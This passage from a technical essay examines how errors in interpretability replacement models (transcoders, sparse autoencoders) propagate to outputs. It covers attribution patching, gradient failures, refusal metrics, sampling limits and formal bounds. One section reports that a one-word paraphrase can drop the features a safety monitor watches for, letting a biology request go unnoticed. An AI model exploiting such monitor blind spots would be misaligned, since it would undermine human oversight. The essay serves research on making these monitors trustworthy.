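A large contribution also doesn't explain what the transcoder missed. In the scrambled malware request example, the estimator could show which error nodes had the most effect on the refusal, but those nodes would still have no readable description. A defect that contributes little to one output may still matter for other outputs or other prompts.

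### How layer errors affect average loss

Quantisation is another way to replace a network with an approximate version. It stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, so every layer has a small error. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) gives a formula for the effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss:

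new perplexity ≈ original perplexity + α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + αₙtₙ²

Here tₗ is the size of the error in a layer's weights relative to the size of the weights. The constant αₗ depends on the layer but not on the quantisation method. The formula holds only for small errors.

The errors enter as squares because training has brought the average loss close to a minimum, where its gradient is zero. A particular logit on a particular prompt is usually not at a minimum, so its error depends on the first-order products λ·r, which can have either sign and can cancel. A sum of squares can therefore model the average loss well but a chosen output poorly.

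The theorem also doesn't justify the usual reconstruction error. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that it covers errors in the weights, not the average squared error in a layer's outputs on real data, which transcoder training minimises. Even for the loss, the gradient may not stay close to zero. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) finds that deviations build up during quantisation until the first-order term matters, and that including it when adjusting the remaining weights reduces the loss more accurately.

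### Adding layers where the estimated error is largest

If the contributions are accurate, they should show where extra capacity would help most. The two methods for choosing network depth test this idea, although not on replacement models.

In a residual network, each layer adds a change to the activations, xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + hF(xₖ₋₁, θₖ), where θₖ are the layer's parameters and h is a step size. A simple solver uses the same formula to step a differential equation forward in time. As the number of layers grows and the step size shrinks, the network approaches a neural ODE, a differential equation in which depth takes the place of time. A real network is then a solution on a coarse grid, and inserting a layer refines the grid.

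Hintermüller and colleagues take the training objective as the quantity of interest, which is the loss plus a penalty on parameters that are large or change quickly with depth. Since training chooses the parameters as well as the activations, their error formula has three residuals, which come from the network's equations, the adjoint equations and the condition that the parameters are optimal. Standard backpropagation computes the adjoint. The ideal solution is unknown, so they approximate it by drawing smoother curves through the values at the layers.

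After each round of training, the method computes every interval's contribution and inserts a layer in the middle of the interval with the largest contribution. The new layer's parameters start as the average of its neighbours' parameters, and training continues.

Their main test used points on a plane in five classes, with boundaries that follow the contour lines of a hilly surface. Each layer had only five activations, and the networks grew from 2 intervals to 15. These are the average results from ten random starting points:

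| Where the new layers went | Accuracy with stronger penalty | Accuracy with weaker penalty | Time with weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution | 90.1% | 97.0% | 226 s |
| Random interval | 87.1% | 95.5% | 188 s |
| Smallest contribution | 80.4% | 86.7% | 156 s |
| All 15 evenly spaced from the start | 88.2% | 95.8% | 21 s |

With both penalties, inserting layers where the contribution was largest worked best and inserting them where it was smallest worked worst, so the contributions are clearly useful for choosing where to put a layer. The adaptive method's advantage over training the full network from the start is less convincing. With the weaker penalty, the advantage was 1.2 percentage points, while results from different starting points typically varied by about 2 points, and the adaptive method took 11 times as long. Inserting several layers at once with Dörfler marking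 cut the time to 120 seconds and kept the accuracy at 97.1%.

A second test, on two interlocking spirals, compared the estimate with the error relative to a much deeper network. The effectivity index was of order one when the penalty was strong enough. With weak penalties, training often failed to reach an optimum and the index moved away from 1, because the estimator doesn't measure the error from incomplete training.

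Krishnanunni and colleagues let a network's parameters vary in a straight line from one layer to the next and estimate the error from that restriction. On a smooth function of two variables, their method grew a network from 3 hidden layers to 17, with five neurons in each. They compared it with a baseline network and with other ways of growing one:

| Method | Mean squared error on test data | Training time |
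|---|---|---|
| Layers at the largest estimated error | 0.0000090 | 46 min |
| The same, stopped early | 0.000025 | 14 min |
| Baseline network | 0.000038 | 9 min |
| Layers at random places | 0.000094 | 5 min |

Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since the other methods that grow a network stopped once an added layer no longer helped. Krishnanunni and colleagues also report that their method had the lowest error of those they compared when a network had to infer a fluid's initial swirling from ten later measurements.

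They describe their estimate as a computable upper bound, but in practice the bound is not guaranteed, because the estimate leaves out the remainder and approximates the unknown curvature of the ideal parameters from the values at neighbouring layers. To check the estimate, they assumed that the ideal network's loss was zero, so the "true error" in the comparison was the trained network's loss.

Both methods estimate the distance to an ideal network that nobody can run, and they assume that training has reached an optimum. An estimator for a replacement model avoids both problems, because the original network serves as the reference and the formula accepts any activations. A comparable experiment would start with a small transcoder and add features to the layers whose repair should reduce the output error most. Two other transcoders would get the same number of extra features, one with them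 spread evenly across layers and the other with them added where reconstruction error is highest. The researcher would measure the output error of all three directly on new prompts.

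## When gradient-based estimates fail in neural networks

A backward pass computes a network's adjoint almost exactly, so the estimator's main weakness is its assumption that the output changes in proportion to the defect. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a layer defect may be large.

Suppose the quantity of interest is Q = max(0, x − 2), which is zero until x exceeds 2. The replacement model gives x = 1.9 and the original gives x = 2.5, so the defect is 0.6 and the true error in Q is 0.5. The gradient of Q at x = 1.9 is 0, so the estimated error is also 0.

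| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement's value, 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Original's value, 2.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average of these two | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of 10 evenly spaced points between them | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Average over the whole path | 0.833 | 0.5 |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends worked well in the earlier examples because those functions were smooth. Here the slope jumps at 2, so the cubic remainder no longer applies. The last two rows use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from one value to the other. With enough points it gives the exact change, but each point takes another backward pass.

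### Attribution patching

The best evidence on how well gradients predict large changes comes from activation patching, a related technique that runs a model on one prompt but gives one component the activation it had on a contrasting prompt. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The teacher", swap in one neuron's activation from "The teachers", and measure how much the model's preference for "is" over "are" changes. Each swap needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

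Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated change in Q = (a′ − a) · ∂Q/∂a

Here a is the component's activation and a′ is its activation on the other prompt. The estimator for replacement models also multiplies a defect by a gradient, so tests of attribution patching are relevant to it. But a defect can change a whole layer's output at once, and Kramár and colleagues cite a suggestion that gradients may do worse for such large components than for single neurons.

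### Saturation, rescaling and cancellation

Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. Once one token has nearly all the attention, small changes in its score hardly affect its share. If its score is 6 higher than the only other token's, its share is 99.75%. Suppose a defect lowers this difference by 8. The gradient predicts that the share will fall to about 98%, but it falls to 12%.

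Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for every attention score takes less computation than two runs of the model. In a test of Pythia-12B, an open research model, on a prompt about countries and cities, this change accounted for most of the improvement in finding attention components that the gradient had missed.

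Two defects can also have a joint effect that neither has alone. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two tokens each receive half the attention and have the value 1, while a third token has the value 0. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens leaves the result at 1, because the attention moves to the other. Removing both scores lowers the result to 0. The gradient for each score is close to zero, which is right for that score alone, but the sum of the two estimates misses the joint effect.

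Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They divide the activations by a measure of their overall size, so changing one activation rescales the rest. For example, dividing the activations 3 and 4 by their length, 5, turns the first into 0.6. Setting the 3 to zero lowers this result by 0.6, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.38. Raising the 3 to 12 increases the result by 0.35, but the gradient predicts an increase of 1.15. Edin and colleagues hold the scaling factor fixed during the backward pass. In this example, that gives the right answer for setting the activation to zero, but it predicts an increase of 1.8 for raising it to 12, which is worse than the ordinary gradient's prediction.

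Another correction applies to products of two numbers that depend on the same input. If x = 3, the product of 4x and 5x is 180. Setting x to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, so the correction halves the gradient. But if a small defect lowers x from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the halved one predicts 6. These corrections estimate the effect of removing several components together, so anyone estimating the effect of small layer defects should test them before adopting them.

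When two effects nearly cancel, a small percentage error in one can cause a large percentage error in their total. Suppose a defect raises Q by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This can reveal a component that a single pass would miss. Because the average discards the signs, it can help choose which defects to test but can't replace the signed contributions in an error estimate.

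### How well gradients match real swaps

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with true swaps for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of the estimates was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

They also tested two corrections. One adds the second-order term, which accounts for the change in the gradient and needs one more backward pass. The other divides the swap into five steps and applies the second-order correction at each. The table gives the errors for some of their tests. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name.

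| Model and task | Gradient alone | Second-order | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

In three of these five cases, the corrections helped little or, with a single second-order step on Pythia-410M, made the estimate much worse. Zhang and Wang attribute the failure on Pythia-410M to the swap being too large for a second-order formula.

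The remaining errors are harder to explain. A path average should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, yet integrated gradients on Pythia-410M still had an error of about 18% with 35 points. On the Gemma factual task, two path methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but both miss the true effects by about 41%. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearity in the later layers, but using more points should remove that kind of error. The gradient calculation and the swaps may not have measured exactly the same change.

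Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. In the max(0, x − 2) example, their procedure would flag the estimate because it is zero, but the correction would not change it because the second derivative at 1.9 is also zero.

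Gradients can rank components usefully even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B by activation times gradient, using questions that the model answered correctly. Setting the top ten features to zero reduced the share of exactly correct answers to 51%, compared with 92% for the top ten ranked by activation alone.

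### Integrated gradients in sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used gradients to find the small set of features behind a particular behaviour. They trained sparse autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and treated each feature, and each autoencoder's reconstruction error, as a component they could swap. They then kept the components with the largest estimated effects on the output. When the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of its performance. When they used neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of its performance.

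The plain gradient was accurate for most of these components, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Those activations pass through almost the whole network before they reach the output, so there are more nonlinear steps in between. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with 10 points:

estimated change in Q = (a′ − a) · average of ∂Q/∂a along the path from a to a′

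The extra computation was feasible because the model was small. Software can process components in parallel only if none depends on another, so the extra computation grows with the network's depth as well as the number of points.

### Top-k selection in Pythia-70M

A small change in one feature's score can alter which k features a TopK autoencoder keeps. Suppose it keeps one feature out of two, with scores of 1.00 and 0.98. Lowering the first score by 0.03 changes the activations from (1.00, 0) to (0, 0.98), but a gradient-based estimate that holds the original selection fixed gives (0.97, 0).

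Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often removing one feature changes which features a later autoencoder selects in Pythia-70M. The main test used two public autoencoders, at layers 3 and 4, each of which keeps 16 of its 32,768 features. Li removed one active feature at layer 3 and compared the predicted feature activations at layer 4 with the true ones. The set of features kept at layer 4 changed in 84% of cases.

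An attribution graph keeps the original selection. Its median error was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the scores and selects the top 16 again, which lowered the error to 0.121. Most of the attribution graph's error therefore came from keeping the original selection. When Li reduced a feature's activation by only 10%, the errors were 0.017 for the attribution graph and 0.010 for the margin graph, because the selection changed much less often.

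Li then tested whether better feature predictions gave better output predictions. The quantity of interest was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Li wrote each set of predicted features back into layer 4, ran the rest of the model and compared the change in the output with the change that the original intervention caused. Across 4,893 interventions with a large enough effect on the output, these were the average errors:

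| Features written into layer 4 | Error in logits |
|---|---|
| Gradient prediction with the original selection | 0.146 |
| The same with randomly chosen extra features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact features after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Gradient prediction with a new selection | 0.285 |

The exact features did worse than predicting no change because Li held the autoencoder's reconstruction error at its value from before the intervention, and that error changes whenever the selection does.

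In the two-feature example, suppose the activations are (1.00, 0.98). The autoencoder keeps only the first feature, so its output is (1.00, 0) and its reconstruction error is (0, 0.98). After the change, the true activations are (0.97, 0.98) and the exact features are (0, 0.98). Adding the old reconstruction error to the exact features gives (0, 1.96), which is far from the true activations. Adding it to the gradient's wrong features, (0.97, 0), gives (0.97, 0.98), which matches the true activations exactly.

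In a check of the code, Li updated the reconstruction error along with the exact features, and the model reproduced the true output change to within rounding error. The remaining 0.269 therefore comes from leaving part of the activation out of date, not from linearisation. The test covers one pair of autoencoders and one task, but the mechanism applies to any TopK autoencoder whose reconstruction error a researcher holds fixed.

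An estimator that weights each layer's whole defect avoids this problem, because each defect is a difference between complete activation vectors. Its gradients also pass through the original layers rather than through a transcoder's feature selection. In the mirror form of the estimator, the gradients pass through the replacement layers, so the feature selection does affect them.

### Checking the linearisation

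The average effectivity index over a sample of prompts can hide serious failures. If five prompts have indices of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.8, the average is 1.0, but two of the five estimates are badly wrong. It is better to report the median and the range containing, say, the middle 80% of prompts. The index also becomes unstable when the true error is close to zero. An estimate of 0.03 for a true error of 0.01 has an index of 3, though it misses by only 0.02. The report should therefore also give the misses in the units of Q.

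Where the index is not close to 1, the researcher can use more path steps. Software can do this for all the layers together by running the original network with a fraction of each defect, from 0 to 1, subtracted after its layer. Each fraction needs one forward and one backward pass, and the software then weights the defects by the average gradients. In the earlier three-layer example, the true error was 2.236. The gradients at the replacement's activations gave a total of 2.078, while gradients from a single run with half of each defect subtracted give 2.234.

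The researcher should add steps until the total and the separate contributions stop changing. The total should then match the measured error. If it converges to a different number, the backward pass probably contains a mistake, such as accidentally holding attention patterns fixed.

Since errors in the contributions can cancel, the researcher still has to run some defects separately through the network. These should include some with small estimates, because testing only the largest would miss a defect like the one in the max(0, x − 2) example, whose estimate is zero. For attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues swap random groups of components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that the gradient missed. They assume that the effects of the components in a group roughly add up.

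A few exact measurements can also correct estimates that nobody has checked. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) made 256 true swaps in each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. They used some swaps to check a sample that included both large and small estimates, and the rest to check the largest estimates. They added the sample's median error to every estimate they hadn't checked. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

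The correction needs a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were also unreliable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task, but increased it by 52% on the name task in one model.

If only a few defects matter, substituting them all may be simpler than computing gradients. In Li's timing test on a data-centre graphics processor, recomputing 48 interventions exactly through one block of Pythia-70M took 2.9 milliseconds, while building and using the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

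## Choosing the safety quantity and covering the inputs

An error estimate built from defects and gradients applies to one number on one prompt, but a safety claim is usually about behaviour over many prompts, for example that a model refuses to help with malware however the user words the request. To support such a claim with a replacement model, a researcher has to choose a number that represents the behaviour and then account for the prompts that nobody ran.

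### Four candidate quantities

A researcher can turn refusal into a number Q in several ways. Q can be the logit of a word that opens a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the logit of a word that opens a compliant answer, such as "Sure". It can also be the log-probability of one particular harmful answer, or the output of a probe, a small, usually linear classifier trained to detect something like harmful intent from a layer's activations. The researcher can also have the model write many full answers and set Q to the share that a judge labels harmful.

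| Quantity | Differentiable? | What it misses | How it can match for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal logit minus compliance logit | Yes | Other openings, and everything after the first token | A third opening overtakes both |
| Log-probability of one harmful answer | Yes | The same content in other words | Errors at different tokens cancel |
| Probe's score | Yes | Whatever later layers do | The replacement preserves what the probe measures and little else |
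| Share of harmful long answers | Not through a single sampled answer | Harms too rare for the sample, or that the judge overlooks | Both models fail equally often, but on different prompts |

The replacement can match the original's logit difference exactly and still behave very differently. Suppose the original gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the replacement gives them 5, 3 and 7. The difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" is 2 in both models. But if these are the only possible openings, the original starts with "Sorry" 87% of the time and the replacement starts with "Here" 87% of the time. Comparing the total probability of all refusing openings with that of all compliant ones avoids this problem, and the logarithm of their ratio is still smooth. However, this comparison doesn't detect when a model apologises and then complies.

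The log-probability of a 200-token answer is a sum of 200 terms, so small errors can add up. If the replacement overstates each term by 0.01, it overstates the answer's probability by a factor of about seven. Even if the replacement matches the log-probability exactly, that match applies only to this wording of the answer and not to paraphrases of it.

A linear probe suits the adjoint method because its gradient at its own layer is its list of weights. The probe's score doesn't depend on later layers, so their adjoints are zero. The replacement could therefore reproduce the score exactly and still turn a refusal into compliance through errors in those layers.

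The share of harmful answers is the quantity closest to the safety claim, but it is the hardest to differentiate. A small change in the activations either leaves a sampled answer unchanged or swaps one token for another. The probability of a harmful answer does change smoothly. Its gradient is the average, over sampled answers, of the gradient of each answer's log-probability, with harmless answers counted as zero. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, almost every sample contributes nothing and the gradient estimate is very noisy. It is more practical to find the important defects with a logit difference, then compare full answers prompt by prompt to see whether repairing those defects changes what the model writes.

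### Small choices that change the score

Even after the researcher has chosen Q, the fidelity score depends on how they measure it. The clearest evidence comes from circuits, small parts of a network that researchers believe perform a particular task. To test a circuit, they disable the rest of the network and measure how much of Q remains. For the name task described earlier, the original test found that a circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. That test disabled whole attention heads, although the circuit is defined by connections between heads. When a retest disabled every connection outside the circuit, the circuit's preference for the right name was nearly 150% of the full model's.

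The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong by a factor of two on each prompt. In the retest of the name circuit, the ratio was above 10,000% on some prompts.

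Disabling a component can mean setting it to zero or to its average value, among other options. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used each of these two methods to find circuits in small vision networks. They then checked whether each circuit's output stayed within a tolerance when the disabled parts could take any value that a range of images produces. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 46% of the circuits found with zeros passed, compared with 33% of those found with averages. On traffic signs, the figures were 38% and 41%, so neither method was clearly better overall.

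Replacement models involve similar choices, such as whether to replace one layer or all of them and whether to hold the attention patterns fixed. A local replacement model that keeps its corrections gets a perfect score for any Q, so a researcher has to state these choices with the score. Anyone who tries several versions and reports the best will overstate the fidelity.

### What a single target leaves out

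Judging a replacement model by one chosen output can hide harms nobody anticipated. If a researcher adds features only where they reduce the error in refusals, the replacement may still lack the computation that makes the original model leak a password.

A replacement model can also match an output without matching the computation behind it, as the end-to-end autoencoders showed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of that replacement. People easily overlook this because the designers made the replacement agree with the original model on the chosen measure.

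Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gives an example from a model with about 8,000 parameters that closes quotation marks and brackets. Somani replaced some of its attention heads with short, readable programs and retrained the model to restore its behaviour. In one run the outputs became almost identical to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.0000074, but the programs didn't explain those outputs because the model could do the task without them.

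One reply is to declare several goals, weighted so that their errors don't cancel. The researcher can add a goal whenever someone thinks of another harm, but this can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

We can also intervene on both models, as in the tests of attribution graphs, and check whether Q changes by the same amount. An intervention can expose a bypass like the one in Somani's model, because removing the program doesn't change the answer. But when Somani trained the model to make each replaced head important, the mechanism moved to a later head. A model that passes the interventions used in its training may therefore fail others.

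*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits against three criteria: the circuit should perform as well as the full model, the model should lose the ability when the circuit is removed, and the circuit should have no redundant connections. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand met all three. None of the four found in trained models matched the full model's performance, though one met the other two criteria and another had no redundant connections. A single fidelity score would not show these differences.

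The researcher can also keep a global measure, such as the KL divergence, alongside the chosen output. A small average KL divergence limits how many prompts can have a large one. If the average is 0.0001, at most 0.5% of prompts can have a divergence of 0.02 or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 0.0001. On the remaining prompts, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any set of next tokens to 0.1.

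This protection weakens for long answers because the divergences of successive tokens add up. With an average of 0.0001 per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 0.02, and the limit is still 0.1. With 0.01 per token, the total is 2 and the limit is 1, which allows any change. The 0.5% of prompts that the average leaves unprotected could include all the dangerous ones.

### What a clean sample proves

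Suppose a researcher counts a prompt as a failure if the error in Q exceeds a fixed tolerance, draws 10,000 prompts independently and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. For other large samples, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that handles a million such prompts a day would have 300 failures daily.

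The calculation requires independent prompts. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 requests with 100 paraphrases each, and all paraphrases of a request give the same result, the sample contains only 100 independent cases and the limit is about 3%. The calculation also requires the researcher to choose the replacement model before seeing the results. Someone who tests 20 replacements on the same prompts and picks one without failures needs a limit that holds for all 20, which is about 0.06%.

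The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Ordinary users might send a particular scrambled malware request once in ten million prompts, but an attacker who learns that it works can send it every time.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use sampling and a sparse autoencoder to bound a language model's average loss. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss on new text. The bound is this loss plus the average change in loss that the replacement causes, a penalty for features that did not appear in earlier text, and an allowance for the limited sample.

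For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 text samples, these terms are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, so the bound is 7.92 bits. The original model's measured loss was 5.29 bits. Much of the gap arises because the bound includes the effect of the reconstruction twice, once in the measured loss and once as the change in loss.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. This is a low standard, since the autoencoder at layer 30 met it even though the model's most likely token stayed the same in only 67% of cases. The autoencoders they tested at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 couldn't meet it with any amount of data, because the measured terms alone exceeded 16.97 bits. The bound also concerns average loss on English web text, so a failure on a few dangerous prompts would hardly affect it.

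### Searching for failures

A search can find failures that random sampling would probably miss. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) searches for small changes that alter the features a researcher would read from a replacement model. It compares the 20 strongest features before and after each change by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. If the two lists share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

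They searched around the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produce. When the paraphrases replaced a single word with a synonym, the overlap for an autoencoder on GPT-2 fell to 0.27 at the worst layer. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, it fell to 0.05. For an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.62 and 0.33.

In one example, the original sentence asks how "someone could culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and one permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". For the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features had biological descriptions. The search found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight, so a safety monitor that looked for them would have missed the request.

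The point is a list of activations within the range that the paraphrases span, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A change in features doesn't prove that the replacement is unfaithful either, because the original model's output may have changed too. GPT-2 changed its own next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. A test of fidelity should search for prompts where the two models give different values of Q.

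One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a replacement model is always accurate, but a search that finds no failures does not set an upper limit on the error, because a better search might still find a failure.

### Bounding the error over a set of inputs

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a range of requirements for a simplified model, from agreement on a finite sample to agreement on every possible input. Software can inspect the leaves of two decision trees to check quickly whether the trees always agree. For neural networks, no known method is fast in every case, so software usually computes an upper limit on the difference between their outputs.

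The exact sum from the hybrid networks gives such a limit. Consider a set of inputs, such as all paraphrases of a request. Let δₗ be the largest value, ignoring signs, that any component of the defect at layer l can take over that set. Let Λₗ be the largest possible sum of the absolute gradients of Q with respect to that layer's activations, anywhere between the original and replacement outputs for the layer. Then for every input in the set

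|Q(xₙ) − Q(x̂ₙ)| ≤ Λ₁δ₁ + Λ₂δ₂ + … + Λₙδₙ

In the earlier two-layer example, the original doubles its input and squares the result, while the replacement multiplies by 1.9, squares and adds 0.1. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the first defect is at most 0.11 and its gradient is at most 4.4. The second defect is 0.1 and its gradient is 1. The bound is therefore 0.11 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.584, while the largest true error is 0.372. The bound is larger partly because it adds the effects of the two defects, even though the second cancels some of the first.

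In a real network, the software has to find these maxima without trying every input. A simple method calculates a range for each activation and passes the ranges from layer to layer. The ranges form a box, which does not capture how the activations vary together.

Suppose every layer rotates two activations by 45 degrees, and both start between −1 and 1. The corner (1, 1) can land on an axis at distance √2 from the origin, so the box that bounds the activations has to become √2 times as wide. The next layer rotates this larger box, including corners that no input can reach. After 12 layers the box is 64 times its original width, although the true activations again lie between −1 and 1. Bounds on gradients can grow in the same way when the software combines the worst case at each layer, even if no single input causes all of those worst cases.

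Ladner and Althoff use zonotopes, shapes that preserve linear relationships and can be rotated without becoming too large. Nonlinear steps still add error. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, the software can enclose max(0, x) between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. It then treats every value between them as possible, even though each x gives only one. This uncertainty passes to the next layer, where more nonlinear steps add to it.

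### Proofs for trained networks

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use an understanding of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so the true accuracy could be calculated directly:

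| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only combinations with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A similar proof with a cruder limit on one minor part of the network | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The network was equally accurate throughout, and only the proven lower limit changed. In the last row, a poor limit on a part that hardly affects the output made the whole proof useless. Gross and colleagues also approximated several matrices separately and assumed that their errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, even in a network with one layer.

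*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for models that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely.

Hadad and colleagues directly bound the difference between the outputs of a network and a circuit taken from it. They feed both the same image and use software to prove that the difference stays within a tolerance for every small change to that image. Circuits chosen by testing sample images met this requirement 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen with the proof always met it and were only slightly larger. Finding a circuit this way took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second using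 samples.

The networks in those tests were small image classifiers. Somani worked with a language model the size of GPT-2 small and proved that a circuit with three connections chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Running the circuit on each prompt would be enough to check this, but the proof also shows that the answer stays the same when all the final activations change at once by up to 0.01 each, which no finite set of runs could establish.

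To make this possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced attention heads with programs, so the proof applies to the altered model, not the original. The method did not produce a similarly small circuit for brackets, where an exact match needed all 144 attention heads.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that small changes to the dataset used to find a circuit won't change which components it contains. A circuit that is stable in this sense can still give the wrong output.

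Ladner and Althoff come closest to a guaranteed bound for an ordinary replacement model. For each layer of GPT-2, they bound the largest component of a transcoder's layer defect or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Their software tracks the original and the replacement together, so parts common to both can cancel. A typical check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

The bound for the autoencoder was below 1 on a typical sentence at layer 1 but much larger in later layers. A direct search also found larger errors in those layers, so overestimation by the software can't fully explain the increase. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the bound in its objective reduced the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 for every input in the tested range.

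These results don't yet bound a safety output. If every component of a layer can be wrong by 1 and the absolute gradients of a refusal logit sum to 20, errors in that layer alone could change the logit by 20. Ladner and Althoff bound only the defects, so the gradients would need a separate bound.

The results for each layer also don't combine into a proof for the whole model. Carrying the paraphrases through the network made the bounds too loose, so Ladner and Althoff built a new box at each layer from the activations of sampled paraphrases. A complete proof would have to show that every output a layer can produce from its box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6, the box was about five times too small for this. The boxes would also have to cover the activations produced when all the replacement layers run together, which can differ from the original model's.

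Somani's proof covers an altered model and a fixed set of prompts, and Ladner and Althoff's bounds cover single layers. Neither method proves that a replacement model is faithful to a whole, unaltered language model. A developer who relied on such a replacement for a safety claim in 2026 would therefore need to support the claim with samples and searches, whether it appeared in a system card (the document published with a new model) or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use).
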